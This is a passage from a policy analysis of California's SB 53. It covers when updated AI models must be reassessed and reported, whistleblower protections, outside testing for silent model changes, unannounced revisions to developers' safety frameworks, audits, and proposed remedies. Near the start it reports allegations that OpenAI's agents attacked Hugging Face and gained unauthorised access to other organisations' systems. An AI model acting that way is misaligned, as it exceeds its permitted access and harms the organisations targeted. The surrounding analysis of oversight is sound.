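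The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but this suit would test SB 53 only indirectly, if at all. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the main allegations as misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed.

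In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

The dispute over evidence is more relevant to unreported updates than the lawsuit's claims are. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to obtain internal records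 about a publicly known attack. Finding out why staff considered an unannounced update minor would be harder, because the Attorney General would first have to learn of the update.

### Employees who disagree

An employee may be the only person who knows about the decision but took no part in it. LawAI explains that any employee in California, whatever their job, is protected from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 to the government or a manager. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law, but doesn't have to be right. Violations include breaching the company's own framework and failing to publish a required transparency report.

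A narrower group, "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is also protected when reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. LawAI says the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

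A vague criterion weakens this protection too. Suppose an engineer sees that a model has gained 12 points since its last full assessment, and that her managers have decided not to report it. If the framework sets the limit at 10 points, she has good reason to believe the company broke the law. If it leaves the matter to the managers' judgement, she may only be able to say that she would have judged differently. She would then have to argue plausibly that the change was substantial under the statute itself, or show a specific danger of catastrophic harm, which a missed reassessment doesn't usually reveal.

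The act's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, though companies often hire them to run safety evaluations and try to break safeguards. A contractor who tested two versions of a model and noticed a large difference would have no protection under the act for reporting it. Outside evaluation companies aren't protected either, according to LawAI. The California Legislature's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill protected contractors.

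SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except for any allegations against themselves. This channel could be a good way to challenge a decision that a change was immaterial, because the people who receive the complaint can look at the test results. But employees can use it in good faith without having "reasonable cause", and LawAI warns that those who do may have no claim under SB 53's own ban on retaliation if the company identifies and punishes them.

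The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company of this size. A successful lawsuit by the employee would cost more. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. LawAI says employees could win damages. Tech Policy Press criticises the act for unclear remedies and a lack of compensatory and punitive damages, and expects litigation over what relief is available.

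The public may never hear about an employee's report. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, although the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor or other agencies. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information about the reports. The summary might show that several employees had complained about unreported updates, but it couldn't identify the company.

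### What outsiders can detect

Someone without inside information can still check a model for changes by sending it the same questions each week and comparing the answers. A model often gives different answers to the same question even when it hasn't changed, so the tester needs several answers to each question every week and a statistical test to decide whether two weeks' answers differ by more than chance.

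Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tried this on commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the original model themselves and compare its answers with those from each service. They first tried their test on models they had deliberately altered, for example by compressing them. With an average of ten answers per question, it detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 services and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, luck alone would explain only one or two of the 11.

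The result shows that companies can serve something different from the model they name, and that outsiders can sometimes find out. It doesn't show that the 11 services were more dangerous, or that the companies running them meant to mislead anyone. The method is harder to use on closed models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude, because nobody outside the company has the original weights. A tester comparing December's model with January's needs either enough saved answers from January or access to the January snapshot.

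Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a tester checks an unchanged model every week with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Cutting the weekly rate to 0.1% lowers the annual chance to about 5%, but the tester will miss more real changes unless they collect more answers.

Detecting a change is much easier than measuring its risk. For the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two dated versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added non-prime numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Both versions had little ability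 to recognise primes, so the fall in accuracy reflected a large change in behaviour but hardly any change in ability.

A test that compares a model's answers before and after an update would flag an update that stops the model from using bullet points, because almost every answer would change. It could miss an update that helps the model solve a few more virology problems, because that might change almost none of its answers to ordinary questions. An outside tester could ask about virology, but the public model may refuse to answer. Developers can test their models with the safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally can't do.

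Outside testers may also test the wrong product. In the Grok study described earlier, answers on the public website changed sharply while those from the API stayed the same, so someone who tested only the API would have reported no change. None of these methods works on models that a company uses only internally. Outside testing is therefore most useful for raising questions. If a tester finds a large, unexplained difference between two versions, a regulator can ask the company for the assessment it made at the time.

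### When the criterion itself changes

A company can also change the rule it uses to judge an update. If it promises a report after a 10-point gain in its January framework, but after a "material" gain in its June framework, someone who checks a December update against the current framework may find no breach.

*Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how well developers explain such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and closely compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the companies. The pairs contained 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the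 developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. On the strict standard, 64% of these changes were silent, meaning that the account didn't fully identify them. On the lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general area, 30% were silent. For instance, Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", from which readers can learn that the interval changed but not that it doubled. The percentages exclude the other four pairs, all from xAI, which published no account of any of its 88 material changes.

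Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, most of which presumably make a framework stronger. If all 173 counted as strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%. The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that companies often loosen commitments they have already made, but not that their frameworks have become weaker overall.

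On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers left out the subject entirely about as often when they weakened a promise as when they strengthened one. When they weakened one, though, they were more likely to mention the subject without saying how the promise had changed.

#### Trigger clauses

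The results for trigger clauses are the most relevant to updated models, though Zhu's category is broader than the triggers for reassessing an update. It covers both when a company must test and what result crosses a threshold. Of the 60 material changes in this category with an account, 60% were silent on the strict standard but only 18% on the lenient one, the lowest lenient rate among his nine categories. The numbers are too small to show that triggers differ from other clauses, but they suggest that readers can usually learn that something about the triggers has changed and must compare the documents to find out what.

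Some of these changes removed numbers. One Google DeepMind threshold covered AI that makes AI progress substantially faster (“e.g. 2x”) compared with its 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to “historical rates”, and the company's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. xAI replaced a numerical limit on a dishonesty test with general criteria for acceptable risk. Both changes fit the incentive to avoid precise promises, but they don't prove that legal risk was the reason. Google DeepMind also made its change before SB 53 took effect.

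OpenAI added a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework stating that models it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in the changelog covers this addition. The footnote is reasonable for a model far below the threshold, but if OpenAI applied it to one modified version after another, it would allow the gradual growth in capability that a reassessment should catch.

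When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to 3.1, it changed the comparison that decides whether its Risk Reports must cover an internal model. Its two written summaries of the revision didn't mention the change, but readers could find it in the redline Anthropic also published, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53, so readers can't check its description of what changed against the old text.

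Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Only one replacement, Meta's, contained material changes, and one of those changes narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing models to only those that exceed them.

#### How far to trust the numbers

A system built on Anthropic's Claude made the first pass at the coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries. Claude models then repeated the work three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any repeat differed from his answers, and fresh copies of the model coded those entries again without seeing his answers. No other human coded the documents, and Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. The checks therefore show that the procedure gives fairly consistent results, but not that the results are right.

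Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their coding matched Zhu's well on which changes were material, but less well on whether the developer had announced them. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an account identified a change fully or only partly. The strict rate on this sample was 52% and 55% from the other models' coding and 58% from Zhu's, so the headline figure could easily be a few points too high.

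When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. We can be fairly confident that developers' summaries leave out much of what changes, but much less confident in any exact percentage.

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but the justification can explain the reasons for a change without listing every promise that changed. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and signatories must give each update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare the versions itself, even if a company later removes old ones from its website.

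### Would an auditor see the decision?

California's legislature considered outside audits but dropped them. Stanford Law School (2025) analysed an August 2025 version of SB 53 with a section on independent third-party audits. In the enacted law, that section number covers the Department of Technology's review of definitions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also describes the removal. A large developer must still explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency reports must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. If the developer decides that an update needs no report, it doesn't have to state outside evaluators' involvement for that update.

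Illinois will require an annual audit of large developers' compliance from 2028. An auditor who receives the company's internal records could see decisions that outsiders can't, but only if staff wrote them down. If staff discussed an update in a meeting and kept no notes, the auditor might find a release with no report or explanation, but could still ask the company about it.

The auditor would also need a complete list of updates, including new system prompts and tools. A list the company prepares for the audit may omit changes that staff never thought of as updates. Comparing it with the company's automatic deployment logs would be safer, since engineers keep those logs for their own purposes.

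An auditor who checks only a sample of a company's decisions may miss a wrong one. Suppose a company made 40 updates in a year and wrongly judged one of them immaterial. An auditor who examined 10 at random would have a 25% chance of finding it. With three wrong decisions, the chance of finding at least one would be about 59%. The auditor could do better by starting with the updates that most raised scores on dangerous tasks, if the company had measured those scores.

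Even an auditor who examines every decision may miss the accumulated change, because the audit checks whether the company followed its own rule. If the company in the earlier example had promised only to compare each update with the previous version, the auditor could inspect all ten decisions, repeat the tests and correctly conclude that the company followed its framework, even though the changes added up to 40 points. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask whether the final model was "substantially modified" under the statute, and no state has yet defined that phrase.

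A revised framework can mislead an auditor in a similar way. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the baseline. If a company loosened its criterion in June, the auditor needs the old version to judge updates from March. The auditor also needs to compare the two versions to see that an update the company left unreported in September would have required a report in May.

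## Should developers set the criterion, and what could replace it

An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own criterion can't correct a weak criterion. California could take the choice of criterion away from developers, or leave it with them and limit how much can go undisclosed under a weak one.

### Why let developers decide

Four claims support self-set criteria:

1. Developers know their models better than anyone else does.
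2. Nobody has an accepted measure of a substantial change.
3. Numbers fixed in law go out of date.
4. A duty to report every update would bury the important reports and delay safety fixes.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, makes the first claim. It says the law relies on frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The guide's summary doesn't mention modified models, but it lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. One of the guide's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another now works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to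 OpenAI.

Developers' expertise is a good reason to have them measure how much a model has changed, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much change requires disclosure, because that depends on what readers need to know. A developer could publish its scores and let someone else set the threshold. Under "trust but verify", a principle California took from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), outsiders also need something to verify, and a company that decides an update needs no report doesn't have to produce anything.

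The second claim is largely true. METR found that every company's safety policy takes its own approach and that most, unlike those of xAI and Magic, don't rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state, foreign and voluntary rules, reports that states and countries haven't agreed on key definitions or scope either. But a regulator can fix the starting point for comparison before deciding how large a change should trigger reassessment. It could require every developer to compare its current model with the last one it reported on and publish the result.

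John Bailey makes the third claim in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), where he calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but that delay could expose society to serious risks. The companies' experience supports Bailey, since Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger lasted less than two and a half years.

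That objection is strong against writing "fourfold" or "10 points" into a statute, but much weaker against "since the last report" and "every six months", which keep their meaning when training methods change. Legislators can also provide for regular updates to the numbers. California already has its Department of Technology review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, and could add "substantially modified" to the definitions under review.

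The fourth claim is familiar from other fields. The Supreme Court worried about burying shareholders in trivial information, and device manufacturers told the FDA that stricter guidance would multiply submissions. For AI, if a full assessment takes 20 business days, the minimum the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, a developer that updated its model monthly would need 240 of the roughly 250 working days in a year for assessments, unless it ran them in parallel. Requiring a report before every update would also delay urgent repairs. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday to make the model less sycophantic, nobody would have benefited from making it finish a report first.

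A stricter trigger needn't cover every update. If a developer measures how much the model has changed since its last report, it will owe only a few reports a year, however often it updates the model. The law could also let a developer release a safety fix at once and report it later. That exemption would have to be narrow, or developers would start describing upgrades as fixes. It could perhaps cover only changes that restore earlier behaviour or add protection.

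### Why not let them

The main objection is that the company that would have to produce a report also decides whether it owes one. A report takes staff time, may delay a release and can contain embarrassing results, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Governor Newsom's office now argues that the state should set the baseline standards instead of companies. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to AI companies. The law Newsom signed in 2025 similarly lets companies set the criterion for when a modified model requires a new report.

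Another objection is that outsiders can't compare the companies. If Meta reports on an update and Amazon doesn't, Meta's model may have changed more, or Meta may have a stricter criterion. The California Legislature declared in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by developers is required, but reports written to different criteria aren't standardised. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and simply had developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

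Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, since an outsider can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk advocacy group, concludes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It also credits five companies with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so legal pressure can also lead companies to disclose more.

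Defenders of self-set criteria can reply that companies have other reasons to behave well, such as protecting their reputation. Google faced months of criticism over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and has since published model cards for its Flash models promptly. But critics could see that Google had released a new model without a card. If a company updates a model without announcing it or changing its name, critics can't see that there is a new version or that its card is missing.

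Liability is a better answer for the worst outcomes. If a model helped cause a disaster, its developer would have to explain in court why it hadn't tested the model for eleven months. Lawyers who foresee that question may insist on a new assessment even when the company's criterion doesn't require one. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability adds no further deterrent once the damages exceed that amount. California also passed up a chance to strengthen this deterrent. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have made developers' liability clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

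The most persuasive reply is that companies already publish more than they promise. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 although its policy didn't require it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card with the required content also satisfies SB 53. Publishing one for each named release therefore covers many of the changes that matter. But the practice covers unnamed updates much less well, and because it is voluntary, a company under commercial pressure can abandon it without breaking a rule.

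The arguments for letting developers set their own criteria are mostly about how large a change must be before it matters, while the arguments against are about who benefits from the chosen threshold and whether anyone can check it. California could therefore let developers choose the size of the threshold for now, but set the baseline for measuring changes itself and require developers to record each decision.

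### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked legislators for

In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for a system card whenever a company deployed a new model or added "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. Under that wording, a model that became steadily better at hacking might never need a new card, because hacking wouldn't be a new capability. The proposal set no baseline or time limit, and it gave companies 30 days to correct violations. A developer that updated its model monthly could publish a missing card after it had already replaced the version the card described.

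Anthropic (2026) went much further in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It proposed that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they serve externally and discussing material changes in capability since the previous report. Between those reports, a developer would owe a system card on releasing a model for general access in either of two situations:

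- The model is materially more capable, in any of four areas of severe risk, than any covered model the company has previously deployed.
- The model has materially weaker safeguards than a previously deployed model of comparable or greater capability.

The capability test can miss a series of small improvements. If a company improves its best model slightly every month, the most capable model it has "previously deployed" is always last month's version. No update is materially better than that, so the company never has to publish a card. Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* avoids this problem by using the models in the latest Risk Report as its baseline, which stays fixed between reports. Legislators who borrow from the framework should use the policy's baseline instead.

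The safeguards test works better because a comparison with any one suitable earlier model can trigger it. A company that weakened its filters a little each month would eventually have weaker safeguards than it had in January, and would have to publish a card. But if the model also became much more capable, January's version would no longer be "of comparable or greater capability", and the company could escape the test by comparing safeguards only with more recent versions. The worst case is a model that becomes more capable while its safeguards weaken, so the rule should also allow comparison with earlier, less capable models.

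The six-monthly report makes up for much of this, because it would reveal any accumulated gain within six months. Anthropic already promises such reports voluntarily, so requiring them would add less work for Anthropic than for competitors that don't.

Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft that would require public reports on new models and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure. If those included SB 53's reporting duty, Congress could override California's trigger before any court or agency had defined it.

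OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two requests, that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and that they strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Both address the attack, but neither would change when a developer has to report on a modified model.

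### Comparing with the last assessed version

Small changes can add up to a large unreported change only if the developer compares each version with the one before, doesn't have to report small changes, and faces no other trigger for reassessment. A remedy can remove one of these conditions or, failing that, reveal the total unreported change.

Requiring a comparison with the last assessed version removes the first condition, but the developer then has to keep the old version working and run its tests on both. Much of this needn't take much effort. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI combines automated tests, which it can run at scale, with deeper assessments by experts. A company could run the automated tests on every version and call in the experts only when the total gain reached the trigger. However, automated tests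 miss things. Kumari also describes a paper from November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

A company could shrink the measured gain without falsifying a score, for example by giving January's model 50 million tokens per attempt and December's only 1 million. The rule would therefore have to require that both versions run with the same settings. It would also have to specify that only a full, published assessment resets the baseline, not a quick screen.

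### A time limit

A time limit would trigger reassessment even when the developer's own criterion didn't. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "vague" on reliability, partly because the law doesn't require developers to keep validating a model or to monitor it for drift. Requiring a report every six months would partly fill that gap.

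The drawback is some wasted work on models that have barely changed, though a company can reduce it by covering several models in one report. A company could also game the limit by releasing its biggest update just after a report, or by reusing old test results under a new date. Anthropic's proposal addresses the reuse indirectly, by having an outside evaluator publish a review of whether each report is rigorous and contains adequate information. Setting a maximum age for test results would be simpler. Anthropic's framework also allows for more than two reports a year if AI progress accelerates.

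### A public log of every version

A public log would list each version a developer deployed, with the date and the kind of change. The log would not remove any of the three conditions, because the company could still compare each update with the last and report nothing. But it would let outsiders count the updates and ask about ones they might otherwise not know about.

Most companies that offer models through an API already keep some kind of log, so the extra expense would be small. Detailed entries about filters could help attackers, but the developer could withhold the details of a safeguard. Companies also often run several variants at once to see which one users prefer, and the developer could list an experiment once it reached a stated share of users.

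The easiest way to make a log uninformative is to write "various improvements" in every entry. The best safeguard is probably a compulsory field naming the last version the developer fully assessed. If that field still listed a January version in December, readers would know how old the evidence was, even if the company had told them nothing else.

### Twelve monthly updates under three remedies

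Suppose a developer publishes a full report on 1 January, when its model scores 30 on a hacking test, and releases an update on the 15th of every month. The updates add 2, 3, 1, 5, 2, 3, 7, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4 points, so the score reaches 66 in December. Any numerical trigger in a rule is a gain of at least 10 points, and the developer publishes any report on an update when it releases that update.

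| Rule | New reports | When | Largest gain in use since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the previous version (no remedy) | 0 | Never | 36 points |
| Comparison with the last assessed version | 3 | April, July and December | 9 points |
| Report every six months | 2 | 1 July and the next 1 January | 20 points |
| Public log | 0, with 12 log entries | Never | 36 points |

The comparison with the last assessed version requires only one more report than the time limit and allows less than half the unreported gain. Adding a six-month limit to the comparison wouldn't require any more reports this year, because the developer never goes six months without one. In a quieter year, with gains of half a point a month, the comparison wouldn't require any reports, while the time limit would still require two.

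If the developer released the same improvements once a quarter, in steps of 6, 10, 10 and 10 points, the previous-version comparison would require three reports instead of none. The last-assessment comparison would require three reports on either schedule, so splitting updates would not reduce the number of reports.

These counts assume exact scores. With real, noisy ones, some reports would come an update early or late.

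### A private record of decisions not to report

A developer could also be required to write down, before each release, why it thinks the update needs no report. Like a public log, this would leave the rule unchanged. The record should state both the gain from the latest update and the total gain since the last full assessment, so that whoever signs it has to look at the total.

The paperwork would take perhaps a few hours per update if the company had already run the tests. Legal exposure is a more serious drawback. A candid note that "two staff thought this was substantial" could become evidence in a lawsuit, so company lawyers would encourage bland notes. Staff could also copy last month's reasons into this month's form. Requiring specific numbers on the form would reduce both problems. A regulator could also treat a missing or backdated record as a violation in itself.

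Someone outside the company has to be able to read the records. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would give evaluators unredacted risk reports and system cards and let them ask the company relevant questions. The documents they would receive don't include decisions not to report, though an evaluator could ask about those. A legislature could require their inclusion by adding one line.

### A default criterion from a regulator

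A regulator could publish a default criterion and let companies depart from it if they explained why. For example, a model might count as substantially modified once its score on any severe-risk test had risen by a stated number of points since its last public report, or once the developer had given it tools, running time or users that the last assessment didn't cover. Companies that accepted the default would no longer use the previous version as the baseline. The other companies' criteria would be easier to compare, because each company would have to describe how its own differed from the default.

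A bad default could do harm, since many companies would adopt it without much thought and might drop stricter criteria of their own. Companies could also avoid the default by giving empty explanations, such as a claim that their models are "unique". The regulator would need the power to reject an explanation, and staff who understood the tests well enough to do so. Drafters could start from the template safety framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which has sections on model reports and on "similarly safe or safer" models.

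California has no agency that can set the criterion today. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make rules, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. New York is better placed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's new AI office will review companies' frameworks with help from an evaluation centre at Binghamton University. Reviewers who read all the frameworks together would quickly see how much the criteria differ.

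California may catch up by defining "substantially modified". In November 2026, its Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations that the Governor's office announced don't define the term, though safety and transparency standards could easily do so. They have no legal force until the legislature acts, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, so a definition of modified models may have to come later or be included in the same bill.

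### Outside review

The agency's report proposes that licensed organisations, independent of the developers, test models throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says these organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. Continuous testing would let reviewers reassess an updated model without waiting for the developer to call the update substantial, whereas an annual check of compliance with the company's own criterion would not.

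This kind of review is the most expensive remedy, and there may not be enough people to do it. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. The framework would give evaluators access to a developer's "most capable models". That makes sense when evaluators are scarce, but it could leave out a cheaper model that had improved for a year.

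The reviewers also depend on the companies they review. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing systems on behalf of the developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Such a reviewer might challenge an obviously dangerous release but accept a company's debatable claim that a change is "immaterial". Anthropic describes a related danger, "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The state's report also recommends considering whether officials should assign evaluators. Assignment would remove much of the pressure,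 because an evaluator that annoyed one company wouldn't lose its next contract.

### Change plans agreed in advance

A developer could follow a change plan like those the FDA approves for medical software. Before it began updating a model, it would agree with a regulator or licensed reviewer on limits, such as a hacking score below 50 and unsupervised runs under eight hours. It would need a full assessment to exceed any limit. It still wouldn't have to report each small change, as long as the changes together stayed within the plan.

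In the monthly example, a limit of 50 on hacking would allow six updates and block the seventh, in July, until the developer had reassessed the model and agreed new limits. This would require fewer reports than the last-assessment comparison, and the company would know from the start roughly when the next one would be due. Unlike a fixed 10-point trigger, the limit can also be set a safe distance below a known danger level.

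The developer would have an incentive to ask for generous limits, and would usually know more than the official negotiating them about how the model was likely to change. A plan that allowed a hacking score of 90 would permit almost anything. A plan would also need to be paired with a time limit, to catch abilities it didn't list.

In a weaker version without a regulator, a developer could state in each public report the scores and conditions that would lead it to publish the next one. If a large developer included that commitment in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the law would require it to keep the commitment, and anyone with access to the later scores could tell when the next report was due.
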